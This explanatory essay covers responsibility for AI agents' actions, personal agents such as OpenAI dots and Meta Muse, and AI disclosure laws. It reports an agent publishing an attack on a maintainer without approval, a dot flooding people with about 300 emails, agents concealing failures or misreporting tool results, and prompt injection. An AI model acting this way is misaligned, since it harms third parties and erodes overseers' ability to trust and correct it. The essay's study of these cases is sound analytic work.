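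The same evening, Grok's account also posted a message that dismissed the complaints with "It's just pixels" and suggested that upset readers log off (Orland, 2026, *No, Grok can’t really “apologize” for posting non-consensual sexual images*). A journalist who saw only this post could have reported, with just as little basis, that xAI was unrepentant.

X itself first responded on January 3. Its safety team did not apologize for what Grok could do, and warned users that prompting it for illegal images could get their accounts suspended, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 15, X said Grok would stop generating images of real people in a state of undress where such images were illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026).

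### Why a chatbot is a poor witness to its own conduct

Unlike most people who apologize, Grok couldn't remember what it had done or look into how it happened unless other software supplied the records. It may have taken the date and the girls' estimated ages from posts in its input, but it couldn't investigate xAI's safeguards, and nothing suggests that it had information about any review. Ball says the apology contained no information, which is true at least of the part about the company's plans.

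The wording of a request and the company's hidden instructions also affect the answer. Someone who asks for a heartfelt apology will probably get one, whether or not the events took place.

Lawyers have treated chatbots as witnesses too. In a copyright case against Google, the publishers Hachette and Cengage quoted output from the company's Gemini model as confirmation that it had been trained on N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season*. Ball points out that a model can't look up its training data. The publishers' law firm replied that it also had long passages that Gemini had reproduced word for word. Those passages are much better evidence because a court can compare them with the book.

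Agents that keep files are in a somewhat better position to say who acted, but their statements still need checking. In a comment on its owner's responsibility, MJ Rathbun wrote that it had received guidance only after the attack, which agrees with the owner's account. In the same comment, it named itself as its own deployer. *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes an agent on Moltbook that wrote, "My human gives me AUTONOMY". That could be an accurate report of its instructions or just the kind of thing that agents on Moltbook write.

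### Does seeing a mind in the machine spare its makers?

Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines about Grok, called this framing "a gift to tech companies that would rather not answer for their products' failures." The philosopher Adriana Placani argued more generally in 2024 that treating AI as human-like distorts judgments about who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies a similar argument to policy. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a law can hide the people who chose the training data and the objective and decided how to use the result.

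The experimental evidence is mixed. A 2024 study by Joo found that people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable, as Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, summarize it. Their own experiments varied what the AI did instead of how human it seemed. In one, about 160 people read a story in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100:

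| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack accounts | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants rated the AI and the user separately, so they could have blamed the AI more without blaming the user less. When the AI chose the method, they blamed the AI more and the user less. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference.

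This shift doesn't have to come from an illusion about minds, because participants learned from the story who had decided what. But the shift gives owners a reason to say their agents acted alone. If people judged the matplotlib case the same way, they would blame MJ Rathbun's owner much less under Shambaugh's first explanation than under his second.

When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story, participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. They then saw the user as less of a cause, but saw the AI as no less of one. So people who blame a machine don't necessarily forget its makers, at least when someone mentions them, which a headline like "Grok apologizes" doesn't do.

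Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check in both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one. One juror assigned 65% to an AI that had deleted business data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

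Jurors who generally saw more agency or feeling in the AI systems they used were hardly more likely to blame the AI (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, both consistent with zero). This counts against a strong link between seeing a mind in AI and blaming it. However, Nguyen and colleagues asked about the systems people used every day, and a juror may see more of a mind in the particular AI that deleted someone's files.

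The researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors had originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole share to the company. Another cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share, the victim would receive $90,000 under the first juror's new split and $75,000 under the second's.

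In 71 of the 97 cases where jurors had blamed the AI (73%), they moved at least part of its share of the blame to the victim or the user. Some of those jurors had only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. A stricter test that allows for this gave 26 of 95 (27%). All the jurors received the same instruction before answering again, so some of the changes may have been ordinary second thoughts.

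Blame can also fall too heavily on a person near the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, while its makers escape it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) likewise argues that when people and AI work as a team, observers shift responsibility toward the people.

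MJ Rathbun's owner doesn't fit Elish's description well, because the owner had control and chose not to use it. A better example would be an employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's messages an hour and takes the blame for the one that goes wrong. The Grok users whom X warned fit the description partly. They bear some blame because they asked for the images, but they didn't design a chatbot that would make and publish them.

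### Describing what the agent did

One response to this uncertainty is to stop describing AI systems as if they acted. Brookings recommends reserving the word "decide" for people and institutions when a decision has legal or material effects. Similar caution would have prevented a false story about Grok's apology. Freire and colleagues add that verbs such as "say" can encourage readers to see an intentional speaker, though they don't think grammar alone makes people do so.

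The rule works less well for the matplotlib attack. If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, it is false to say that "the owner published an attack on a maintainer". Readers of that sentence would also look for an order that nobody gave, and would not learn that the agent could publish without approval. It would be more accurate to say that the owner set up an agent to work unsupervised, and that the agent chose a target, wrote the attack and published it. Freire and colleagues' term "agentic tool" is compatible with this account.

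Describing what the agent did needn't reduce the owner's responsibility. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, even when the employee made the decision. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares and held the employer responsible for 64%, which was enough to make it liable for all the damages. An AI agent isn't legally an employee, but a court or legislature could apply the same reasoning to its owner. This would help Shambaugh only if he could identify the owner.

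## Personal assistants and coding agents that do more than their chat window suggests

MJ Rathbun's owner had to install OpenClaw and give the agent a personality file before it could do anything. By December 2026, people could get their own agent inside ChatGPT, which many of them already used to ask questions. OpenAI calls these agents dots. Meta's rival, Muse, has a free version and works through an app that looks like a text-message thread.

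People can easily mistake both products for chatbots because they look alike. In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) says he read OpenAI's introductory email several times and "struggled to understand what was genuinely new", since he already used AI tools that could read his documents and automate tasks. He began to see the difference only after using a dot for a few days. With most AI tools, the user starts the conversation and decides when to return to it, while a dot takes on a continuing responsibility.

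### What dots and Muse may do unasked

OpenAI launched dots in September 2026, and *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the announcement. Between conversations, a dot can look through the apps its user has connected and run scheduled checks. This unprompted work is read-only, according to Southern's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (2026), so it shouldn't change anything.

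Meta's AI agent Muse can connect to email, calendars, payments, health and shopping services and smart-home devices, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Fast Company Middle East reports that it keeps working after the user closes the app, for instance to negotiate a better price for a car. Muse proposes actions, and a separate program, Sentinel, allows them, blocks them or sends them to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

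The main rules in December 2026 were:

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Opening websites | On the cautious setting, a dot asks before it opens each new site | Muse uses a browser that the user can watch |
| Sending email | A program checks the recipient and the content first | Muse asks first, unless the user has already given permission |
| Buying things | The user approves each purchase, for example with a fingerprint | Muse asks first, then pays with a one-time virtual card |
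| Changing passwords, transferring money | The user has to take over | Meta says Muse can't see passwords directly |

Reports differ slightly on when Muse asks for approval. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that it checks with the user before it sends an email or completes a purchase, while TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says only that such actions "can require explicit approval". Both may be right, because users can give permission in advance for a particular task, service or period.

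The rules for dots described here come mostly from Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), an article by a security site that checked OpenAI's help pages. The user approves a dot's login to a website once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. Someone who remembers approving the login may wrongly think she approves every visit.

### A refund for a television

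Suppose a user tells her dot, "If the TV I just bought gets cheaper, get me the difference." OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes almost the same example, in which a dot notices that a TV is on sale for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

The table breaks her request into steps. It assumes that she has connected her email and chosen the cautious setting for websites, and that she looks only at the chat. The last column is an estimate based on OpenAI's general rules.

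| What the dot does | Does it wait for her? | What she sees in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the receipt in her email | No | Probably nothing |
| Opens the store's website | Yes, the first time | A request to open the site |
| Checks the price every day | No | Nothing until the price falls |
| Reads the price-match policy | No | A sentence about it |
| Signs in to her store account | Yes, until the login expires | A request to approve the login |
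| Submits the refund request | Yes | A request to approve it |
| Answers the store's questions | It depends on her settings | Perhaps only the result |

She set the goal, and the dot chose the steps and decided how to interpret the store's policy. It did about half of the steps without asking her, and it may have kept going for weeks. The chat might show only three requests for approval and a message that $300 is on its way.

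Some of what she misses is harmless, since checking a price changes nothing. But in the last step, the assistant could accept the store's offer of credit instead of cash, making a decision for her that she may never see.

A stranger could also change an AI agent's goal by hiding instructions in a web page or email, a trick known as prompt injection. OpenAI says its defenses reduce this risk but "do not eliminate it".

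She can find out more in the Activity view, which OpenAI added on December 2 and which lists a dot's tasks and the steps it took in each. But she will open it only if she has a reason to think something happened while she was away.

### Three hundred emails about an office move

InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026) retells a Business Insider story about what an AI agent can do unsupervised. A co-founder of the AI startup Plato asked his dot, an OpenAI agent, to organize an office move. He gave it access to his email and an insurance company's contact details, and told it to see the job through. When it came back several times with questions, he told it to manage on its own.

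A few days later he still had no confirmed movers, so he checked. The dot had sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, sometimes three or four in a row to the same person. When someone proposed meeting at 9:00, it asked whether that meant Pacific time. It also told some of the people involved unnecessary details about the others. One email thread became so long that the new building's administrator had to start another.

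The founder knew that the dot could send email without him, but he underestimated how much it would do. If the 300 emails took five days, the dot sent an average of 60 a day, while he saw a few questions in a chat. Opening the Activity view once a week, as Xcelcor advises, would have been too infrequent for this dot.

The movers made a plainer mistake. It took them a while to realize they were writing to a bot, so at first they presumably credited a person with its work. But they noticed the flood of messages before the dot's owner did, because they were receiving them.

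The dot had a lot of agency and did the job badly. The founder found other movers without its help, and he now rereads AI-drafted emails before sending them.

### What makes an agent look like less than it is

A chat window strongly suggests that nothing happens between messages. ELIZA stopped after every reply, as ordinary chatbots do. A dot uses the same kind of window but can keep working after the user stops.

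The word "assistant" may add to this impression. OpenAI used "agents" in the opening line of its September launch announcement, but its help page for new users, *Getting started with your dot*, calls a dot "a proactive assistant". The description is accurate, and a human assistant can have a lot of discretion. But people have also long used the word for software that sets a timer when asked, and someone who expects that kind of assistant is unlikely to expect 300 emails.

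A deferential manner can also mislead. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes setting up a dot he named Puck. At first Puck had access only to its own computer, and it asked permission whenever a task required more. The requests felt natural to him and made him comfortable with "expanding what I let Puck do". They gave him real control over which tools Puck could use. But an agent that politely asks for access to an inbox can lead the user to assume it will ask again before emailing anyone, when that depends on its settings.

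Some of the steps are also hard to find afterward. When Voorhees tried dots in the first week, each user had a single dot and a single thread, and search didn't work in that thread. Finding out what a dot has learned about a user is even harder, because OpenAI says people can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories.

The appearance of these products could make them seem either more or less able to act on their own. OpenAI draws dots as colorful, fuzzy characters, and Muse's users can give it a name and an avatar. In the trust experiments, names and pictures often made a chatbot seem slightly more human, so they might raise a dot's apparent agency. But a dot also looks like a fuzzy toy, and people may not expect a toy to negotiate with an insurer. Finding out which effect is stronger would take an experiment that asks people what they think a dot does without approval, not just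 how human it seems.

### "It's just autocomplete"

Language models learn by predicting text and produce their output one small piece at a time. People who want to deflate claims about AI often call them autocomplete, after the phone feature that suggests the next word, and this is partly true. But after the further training that gives a model its default persona, it no longer simply predicts what a person would have written.

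An agent puts the model in a loop with other software:

1. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that searches her inbox.
2. It produces text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it.
3. Other software reads this text and carries out the command.
4. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it. Much like a phone's autocomplete, the model only produces text at every turn, but the text in step 2 can send an email without someone first tapping to accept it.

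Autocomplete leaves the user to choose the words, needs her approval for each suggestion and stops after a word or two. A dot differs on all three points. According to Engadget, Muse can even connect itself to a new service that has a public interface for other programs, and it can build its own software. Calling such an agent autocomplete is therefore badly wrong about what it can do with the text its model produces, even if the term roughly describes how the model produces it.

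Describing an agent as autocomplete is still useful as a warning about accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that invent tools that don't exist or misreport what a real tool returned. Such failures are unsurprising in a program that produces plausible text, so someone who thinks of an agent this way has good reason to check its reports. She goes wrong only if she concludes that the agent can't have done anything that needs checking.

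### Approving a plan and approving what happens

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programmers. A coding agent reads and changes files and runs programs for a developer, often proposing a plan first. Dhanorkar and colleagues, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

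To see why a plan isn't enough, suppose an agent proposes to find out why a test fails, fix the cause and run the test again. The developer approves. The agent traces the fault to a file that three other programs use, and changes that file. The test passes, but one of the other programs breaks. The agent has followed the plan, because "fix the cause" covers many possible changes. The developer thought she had chosen the steps, but she had approved only a general description of them.

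The agent's own report may not correct her impression. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons for their actions that weren't the real ones. A complete record of the agent's commands and file changes would be better evidence, but an agent can produce such records faster than anyone can read them, and they may be spread across several parts of the system.

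Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people get worse at supervising the longer they do it. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Developers in Dhanorkar's research became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems.

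This argument is plausible, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. It comes from a position paper, and some of the research cited there is about other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The case that people often supervise agents poorly is good, but the case that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill is less convincing. Researchers could establish such a loss only by following the same people for years.

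Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a supervisor needs enough understanding to recognize when to step in and the power to do so. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Dot users usually have that power, since they can pause a dot at any time. The founder could have stopped the 300 emails on the first day, but he didn't know he needed to.

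### Mistaken users and busy users

Someone may leave an agent unchecked because she thinks it can't act alone, or because she knows exactly what it does and would rather spend her time on something else. Her behavior looks the same in both cases, so not checking doesn't show that she has misjudged the agent.

In the earlier example of the email assistant, a check took one minute and cost the user $0.50, while an unchecked message cost her $4 on average. Suppose she now has to open a list of tasks, find the right one and read 40 steps, which takes ten minutes. At $30 an hour, the check costs her $5, so she is right to skip it, even though she knows the assistant sends messages and makes one serious mistake in 50.

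Telling users that the assistant sends messages without approval can help separate those who didn't realize how much it does on its own from those who were saving time. Users who didn't realize would be expected to start checking the messages, if checking is worth the time. Those who were saving time already knew, so they will carry on as before. They need a quicker way to check, such as a short list of the messages that committed them to something.

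Many users are probably somewhere in between. The founder wanted to save time and also underestimated how much the dot would do. A warning that it had sent its fiftieth email might have helped with both, because it would have given him new information without making him look for it.

### When an agent asks too often

People stop reading an agent's permission requests when they come too often, which limits the obvious remedy of making agents ask before they act. Techlicious reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests, and that Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue".

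The 93% figure doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention. If 2% of the requests were bad, a perfect supervisor would approve 98%. To measure attention, researchers would need to know how many of the *bad* requests people approved. They could find out, for example, by slipping in requests that a careful user should refuse.

Still, fatigue is a reasonable worry, and Meta's executives told Axios they designed Muse with it in mind. They wanted Muse to ask about sensitive actions but go ahead with lower-risk ones that the user had already authorized. This would sometimes work better than asking about everything. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, including two with mistakes that would cost $200 each and two with mistakes that would cost $5 each.

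| What the agent asks about | Share of mistakes she catches when asked | What she saves on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 20%, because she has stopped reading | $82 |
| Ten sensitive actions, including both $200 mistakes | 80% | $320 |
| Ten sensitive actions, including one $200 mistake | 80% | $160 |

She saves more with ten questions than with a hundred, even if the agent doesn't ask about one of the costly mistakes. With these figures, asking about everything would be better only if the selection of questions missed about three quarters of the costly mistakes. But that selection is now the main safeguard, and another program makes it where she can't see it.

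Such a program can also miss harm that builds up gradually. According to OpenAI's documentation, an automatic review compares each email's recipient and content with the user's instructions and with safety rules before a dot sends it. A question about Pacific time would pass that review, as would most similar messages. The movers complained about the number of messages, which a program that checks one email at a time can't detect.

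The rules for what a dot must ask about may also loosen. When OpenAI introduced the ChatGPT Wallet that dots use for shopping, in November 2026, users had to approve every purchase. But the company expects people to eventually be able to "delegate purchases entirely to their agent", within limits they set on spending, categories or time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Someone used to a dot that always asks before paying would then have to remember which purchases she had approved in advance, because the chat might look the same as before.

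## Laws that require a machine to say it is a machine

The movers who received 300 emails from an OpenAI dot took a while to realize that a program was writing to them. Since August 2, 2026, companies that supply such agents in the European Union have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. California adopted a much narrower rule in 2018. New York, California and China have since made rules for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or comfort.

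A notice can correct someone who thinks a program is a person, but it helps much less when someone knows it is a program but misjudges how much the program does on its own, or doesn't know that a person is operating it.

### Who has to disclose what

The oldest of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Passing a bot off as human just to make friends doesn't break this law.

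SB 1001 defines a bot as an account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. It is the only one of the five laws compared here that depends on how much of the work people do. If employees write a third of an account's posts, the account may not count as a bot, and its owner would then not have to disclose that the rest are automated. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *AB410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

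The two American laws on AI companions are the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). New York's took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's on January 1, 2026, according to LexBlog. Under New York's definition, a companion remembers earlier sessions, asks about the user's feelings unprompted and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship.

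China's measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, is broader. It covers any AI system intended to interact directly with people, whether for sales or emotional support. A July 2026 amendment gave some companies more time to meet a separate duty to mark generated content but did not delay the disclosure duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

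| Law | Who must disclose | When and how often | Main exceptions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1001 (July 2019) | Anyone using a bot to mislead people for a sale or a vote | No set time | Companies that only host the platform | Individuals can't sue under it directly |
| New York companion law (November 2025) | The operator | At the start, though not more than once a day, then at least every three hours | Customer service, productivity and research tools | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
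| California SB 243 (January 2026) | The operator | To anyone, if a reasonable person would be misled; always to known minors, with a reminder at least every three hours | Customer service and productivity bots, some game characters, simple smart speakers | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's measures (July 2026) | The provider | No set time for the AI notice; extra notices on signs of dependence; a reminder about time every two hours | Customer service, work and study tools without continuing emotional interaction | Government agencies; fines up to about $30,000, or closure of the service |
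| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) (August 2026) | The provider | At the latest, when the person first interacts with it | Cases where it is obvious; systems authorized by law to fight crime | National market surveillance authorities |

Under SB 1001, regulators and plaintiffs may still try to bring claims based on California's unfair-competition law, according to Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use Of Undeclared Bots*. Two days of violations in New York could cost a company as much as the largest Chinese fine, but losing the whole service would be far worse.

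The European Commission (2026) interprets the "obvious" exception narrowly in its guidelines on Article 50, requiring "almost no doubt left" that the other party is AI. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a lifelike robot pet doesn't. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant".

Under the guidelines, a system should also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. A commercial version of Day, the chatbot that answered such a question with "I'm just Day", would therefore break the rule, even with a consent form like the one in the study. The speech models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested would need extra safeguards, since none reliably disclosed that it was AI. The guidelines aren't binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, but the Commission wrote them to influence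 how national authorities enforce the law.

### Four hours with a companion called Emma

Suppose a 16-year-old opens a companion app at 6:00 in the evening and chats until 10:00 without a break. Her companion is called Emma, remembers what she wrote yesterday and asks how she is feeling. What the company owes her depends on where she lives:

| Law | At the start | During the next four hours |
|---|---|---|
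| SB 1001 | Nothing, unless Emma poses as human to sell her something | Nothing more |
| New York | A notice that she isn't talking to a human, if she hasn't had one that day | The same notice by 9:00 |
| SB 243, if the company knows her age | A notice that Emma is AI, though the law sets no time for it | By 9:00, a reminder to take a break and that Emma isn't human |
| SB 243, if it doesn't | A notice only if Emma would mislead a reasonable person | Nothing more |
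| China, if Emma is a virtual girlfriend or sister | The company may not offer her this service | – |
| China, if Emma is something less intimate | A notice that Emma is AI | At 8:00, a reminder of how long she has been using the app, and another if she continues past 10:00 |
| EU | A notice that Emma is AI, in words a child can understand | Probably some reminders, but no fixed interval |

In California, a teenager who gives a false birth date might not get the reminder that she is talking to a machine. The company would then owe her a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake her AI companion, Emma, for a human. A human name alone probably wouldn't cause that mistake in an app that advertises AI companions. New York avoids the problem by requiring the same notices for adults and teenagers.

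China's measures require companies to take steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode, in which parents can see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. The measures require parental consent only for children under 14.

Accounts differ on which users must get China's two-hour reminder. Latham & Watkins list it among the steps a company must take when a user shows signs of dependence. In the full Japanese translation by City-Yuwa (2026), a Tokyo law firm, it is a separate rule for everyone who uses the service for more than two hours at a stretch. The translation is the better guide because it gives the whole article, while Latham & Watkins only summarize it in a table.

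Under the EU guidelines, a single notice is enough in most cases. The guidelines call for reminders when users are children or may become attached to a companion, and both conditions apply here. Because they don't set an interval, one company could remind her every half hour and another once an evening, and both could claim to comply.

The three-hour rules work best for someone who chats without a break. If she chatted for 20 minutes at a time, 12 times in a day, she would also spend four hours with Emma, but she would never reach the three-hour mark if each visit counts as a new interaction. The two American laws don't define when an interaction ends. Participants in the Day study averaged about 23 minutes a session, so most of their conversations would have ended long before a reminder was due.

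### What she still doesn't know

After reading every notice, the girl knows that Emma is a program. She doesn't know whether Emma has goals for the evening, as Day did, or whether the company has designed it to keep her talking. She also can't tell whether any person is following the conversation, which would matter if she were in trouble.

China's measures go furthest beyond requiring notices. They forbid companies to make dependence a goal of the service, to flatter users so much that they become dependent, or to continue a conversation when a user asks to leave. If a user's life appears to be in danger, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A Chinese user therefore has some reason to assume that someone would step in, provided the software recognizes the danger. The two American laws require companies to have a plan for detecting or responding to talk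 of suicide, including referring the user to a crisis service, but don't require them to alert anyone the user knows.

The companion laws mostly leave out the systems with the most actual agency. New York exempts tools designed mainly to make people more efficient, and China exempts work assistants that don't offer continuing emotional interaction. An agent that sends email and spends money could fall outside both laws, while Emma, which can only chat, is covered. These exemptions make sense for laws about loneliness and suicide, but they leave Article 50 as the main disclosure rule for agents.

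In its guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission wants an agent to disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. Under such a rule, the movers would have known whose agent was writing to them, and Scott Shambaugh might have learned at once who owned the agent MJ Rathbun. But Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system, so a company could argue that the guidelines add a duty that isn't in the law.

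The founder who owned the dot would have gained little from a notice, because he already knew it was AI. Under the guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to their users again at key steps, such as when they ask for authorization or report results. That would have helped him only if the agent's report had also mentioned the 300 emails.

Under the guidelines, whether a company has to disclose its use of AI depends partly on who sends the message. It doesn't have to if a customer service employee properly checks an AI draft and sends it herself. If the program sends the reply, the company must disclose the AI, even if an employee could have stepped in.

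None of the five laws requires a company to disclose that a person is hidden behind a machine. Under these laws, 1X does not have to tell a guest who meets a remotely operated NEO about the employee in the headset. A notice that NEO is a robot would add nothing, because the guest can already see that. The laws also would not have required Google to reveal the call-center worker who phoned a restaurant under the name "Google Assistant".

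A notice can even become false. If an employee takes over Emma's side of the chat at 8:55 because the girl seems distressed, the New York notice at 9:00 will state that she isn't communicating with a human when she is. The European approach handles this better, because in services that mix people and AI, the duty applies to the parts the AI produced. A label on each message could show her when the employee joined and when the program took over again.

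### Consumer law and the hidden operator

General consumer law covers some of what the disclosure laws omit. According to the European Commission, EU law forbids traders from misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics, whether by what they say or what they leave out. Sellers must also describe those characteristics clearly before a customer is bound by a contract. The Commission says that sellers of a service such as a companion app may have to disclose AI as one of these characteristics, even when it is obvious to users that they are dealing with a machine.

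The same reasoning should apply in reverse to a robot sold as autonomous. Whether a stranger will control the robot remotely affects the buyer's privacy and what the robot can do when no operator is available, so it looks like a main characteristic of the product. However, the guidelines don't discuss hidden operators, and a court might disagree.

Rules on omissions would be especially useful here because a seller can mislead people with true figures, for example by advertising the share of chores a robot finishes without disclosing how many of them an operator had to take over. To find that number, an authority would need the company's records of operator takeovers.

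These rules protect buyers, so they do little for a guest in a NEO owner's living room or the waiter who took the call from "Google Assistant". They also usually help only after somebody has discovered that a person is operating the machine. A buyer who can't tell a teleoperated robot from an autonomous one has no reason to complain, and skilled operators are harder to detect.

### Do notices and reminders change anything?

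New York lawmaker Alex Bores has argued that people can know they are talking to AI and still begin to treat it as human. He said a reminder "interrupts that process", according to Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*.

The first half of his argument has good support, since knowing that something is a machine clearly doesn't prevent attachment. Weizenbaum's secretary, the testers who said goodbye to GPT-4o and the people who confided in Day all knew, or had been told, that they were dealing with a program.

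The second half is much less certain. None of that evidence compares people who received reminders with people who didn't, so it can't show whether interrupting a conversation weakens an attachment. The same people might have become more attached without any disclosure.

In the interviews at the end of the Day study, seeing Day's instructions apparently changed participants' view of it more than the consent form's statement that it was AI had. But a one-line notice about a chatbot's goals might change people's views far less than a long interview.

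A better experiment would compare the reminders these laws require. New York's tells users that they aren't talking to a human, China's two-hour reminder is about time, and California's reminder for minors combines the two. Researchers could randomly assign adult users of one app to receive one of these messages or none, then measure how attached they were a month later, how often they followed the chatbot's advice and how lonely they felt. If the effect comes from the interruption, the message about time should work as well as the others. The researchers would have to recruit outside New York, where companies must give every user a notice.

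Measuring loneliness would be important because reminders might hurt the people they are meant to protect. Someone with nobody else to talk to probably already knows that Emma is a program, and a reminder three hours into a painful conversation might only make that person feel that no one is there.

The reminder might also backfire and draw her closer to the chatbot. Someone who confides in a machine because it can't gossip, as the engineering student in the Day study seemed to, may confide more when reminded that it is a machine.

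Both possibilities are inferred from how people behave rather than from a test of reminders. Still, a three-hour reminder reaches only people in unusually long conversations, some of whom may be talking that long because they are lonely. Evidence from people who chat for 20 minutes would have little relevance to this group.

Companies could reduce the risk by placing the reminder next to an offer of help from a person. SB 243 requires its reminder "by default", which may mean that users can turn it off, although this isn't explicit in the law. New York's law has no such wording.

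### Why disclose if feelings stay the same?

The European Commission says disclosure should let people make informed decisions about what a system tells them, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust. Disclosure can do this without making people less attached. A girl who stays just as fond of Emma may still check Emma's advice about medication with a pharmacist. It's an open question whether many users do this, but they can't check advice because it came from a machine unless they know that it did.

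The benefit is clearer for people who didn't choose to deal with a machine. If the first email had identified the sender as an AI agent, the movers could have ignored a question about Pacific time or asked to speak to the founder. People can't be expected to find out for themselves whether they're dealing with a machine, since many participants in the AI Security Institute's study didn't ask directly even when told to find out.

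A rule about notices is also easy to enforce. An inspector can open an app, pose as a new user and see whether the notice appears. China's ban on flattering users into dependence is harder to enforce, because officials have to decide how much flattery is too much and whether it caused the dependence. The ban could prevent more harm than a notice, but a company will find it easier to dispute.

Companies may treat the notice as permission for everything else. The EU guidelines state that meeting the disclosure duty doesn't make a system lawful, and that the AI Act's bans and its rules for high-risk systems still apply. A company whose AI companion manipulated a 16-year-old could not defend itself just by showing that it had told her the companion was AI.

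## Proposals for design cues that tell the truth about a system

A company can meet its disclosure duties with a line of text and leave its product's face, voice and manner unchanged. Some researchers want to change those cues so that machines seem less human. Others want to add cues that show who is acting and what a machine may do without a person's approval. So far, the evidence is better for adding cues.

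### What counts as dishonest

In September 2010, people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences agreed on five principles for robotics at a retreat held by two British research councils. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them. The fourth forbids designing robots "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". A simpler version for the public forbids only the exploitation. A robot pet that whimpers when its owner leaves the room would satisfy the simpler version as long as nobody took advantage of her. Under the full version, she should also be able to find out what makes it whimper.

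The group was thinking of toys like this. Once a family had grown attached to one, the maker could claim it had needs that cost money to meet. The group wanted people to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and suggested bar codes on robots or a public register of what each one does. The register could also name the person responsible, as Britain's vehicle register does. A similar register for AI agents might have let Scott Shambaugh look up who owned the agent that attacked him.

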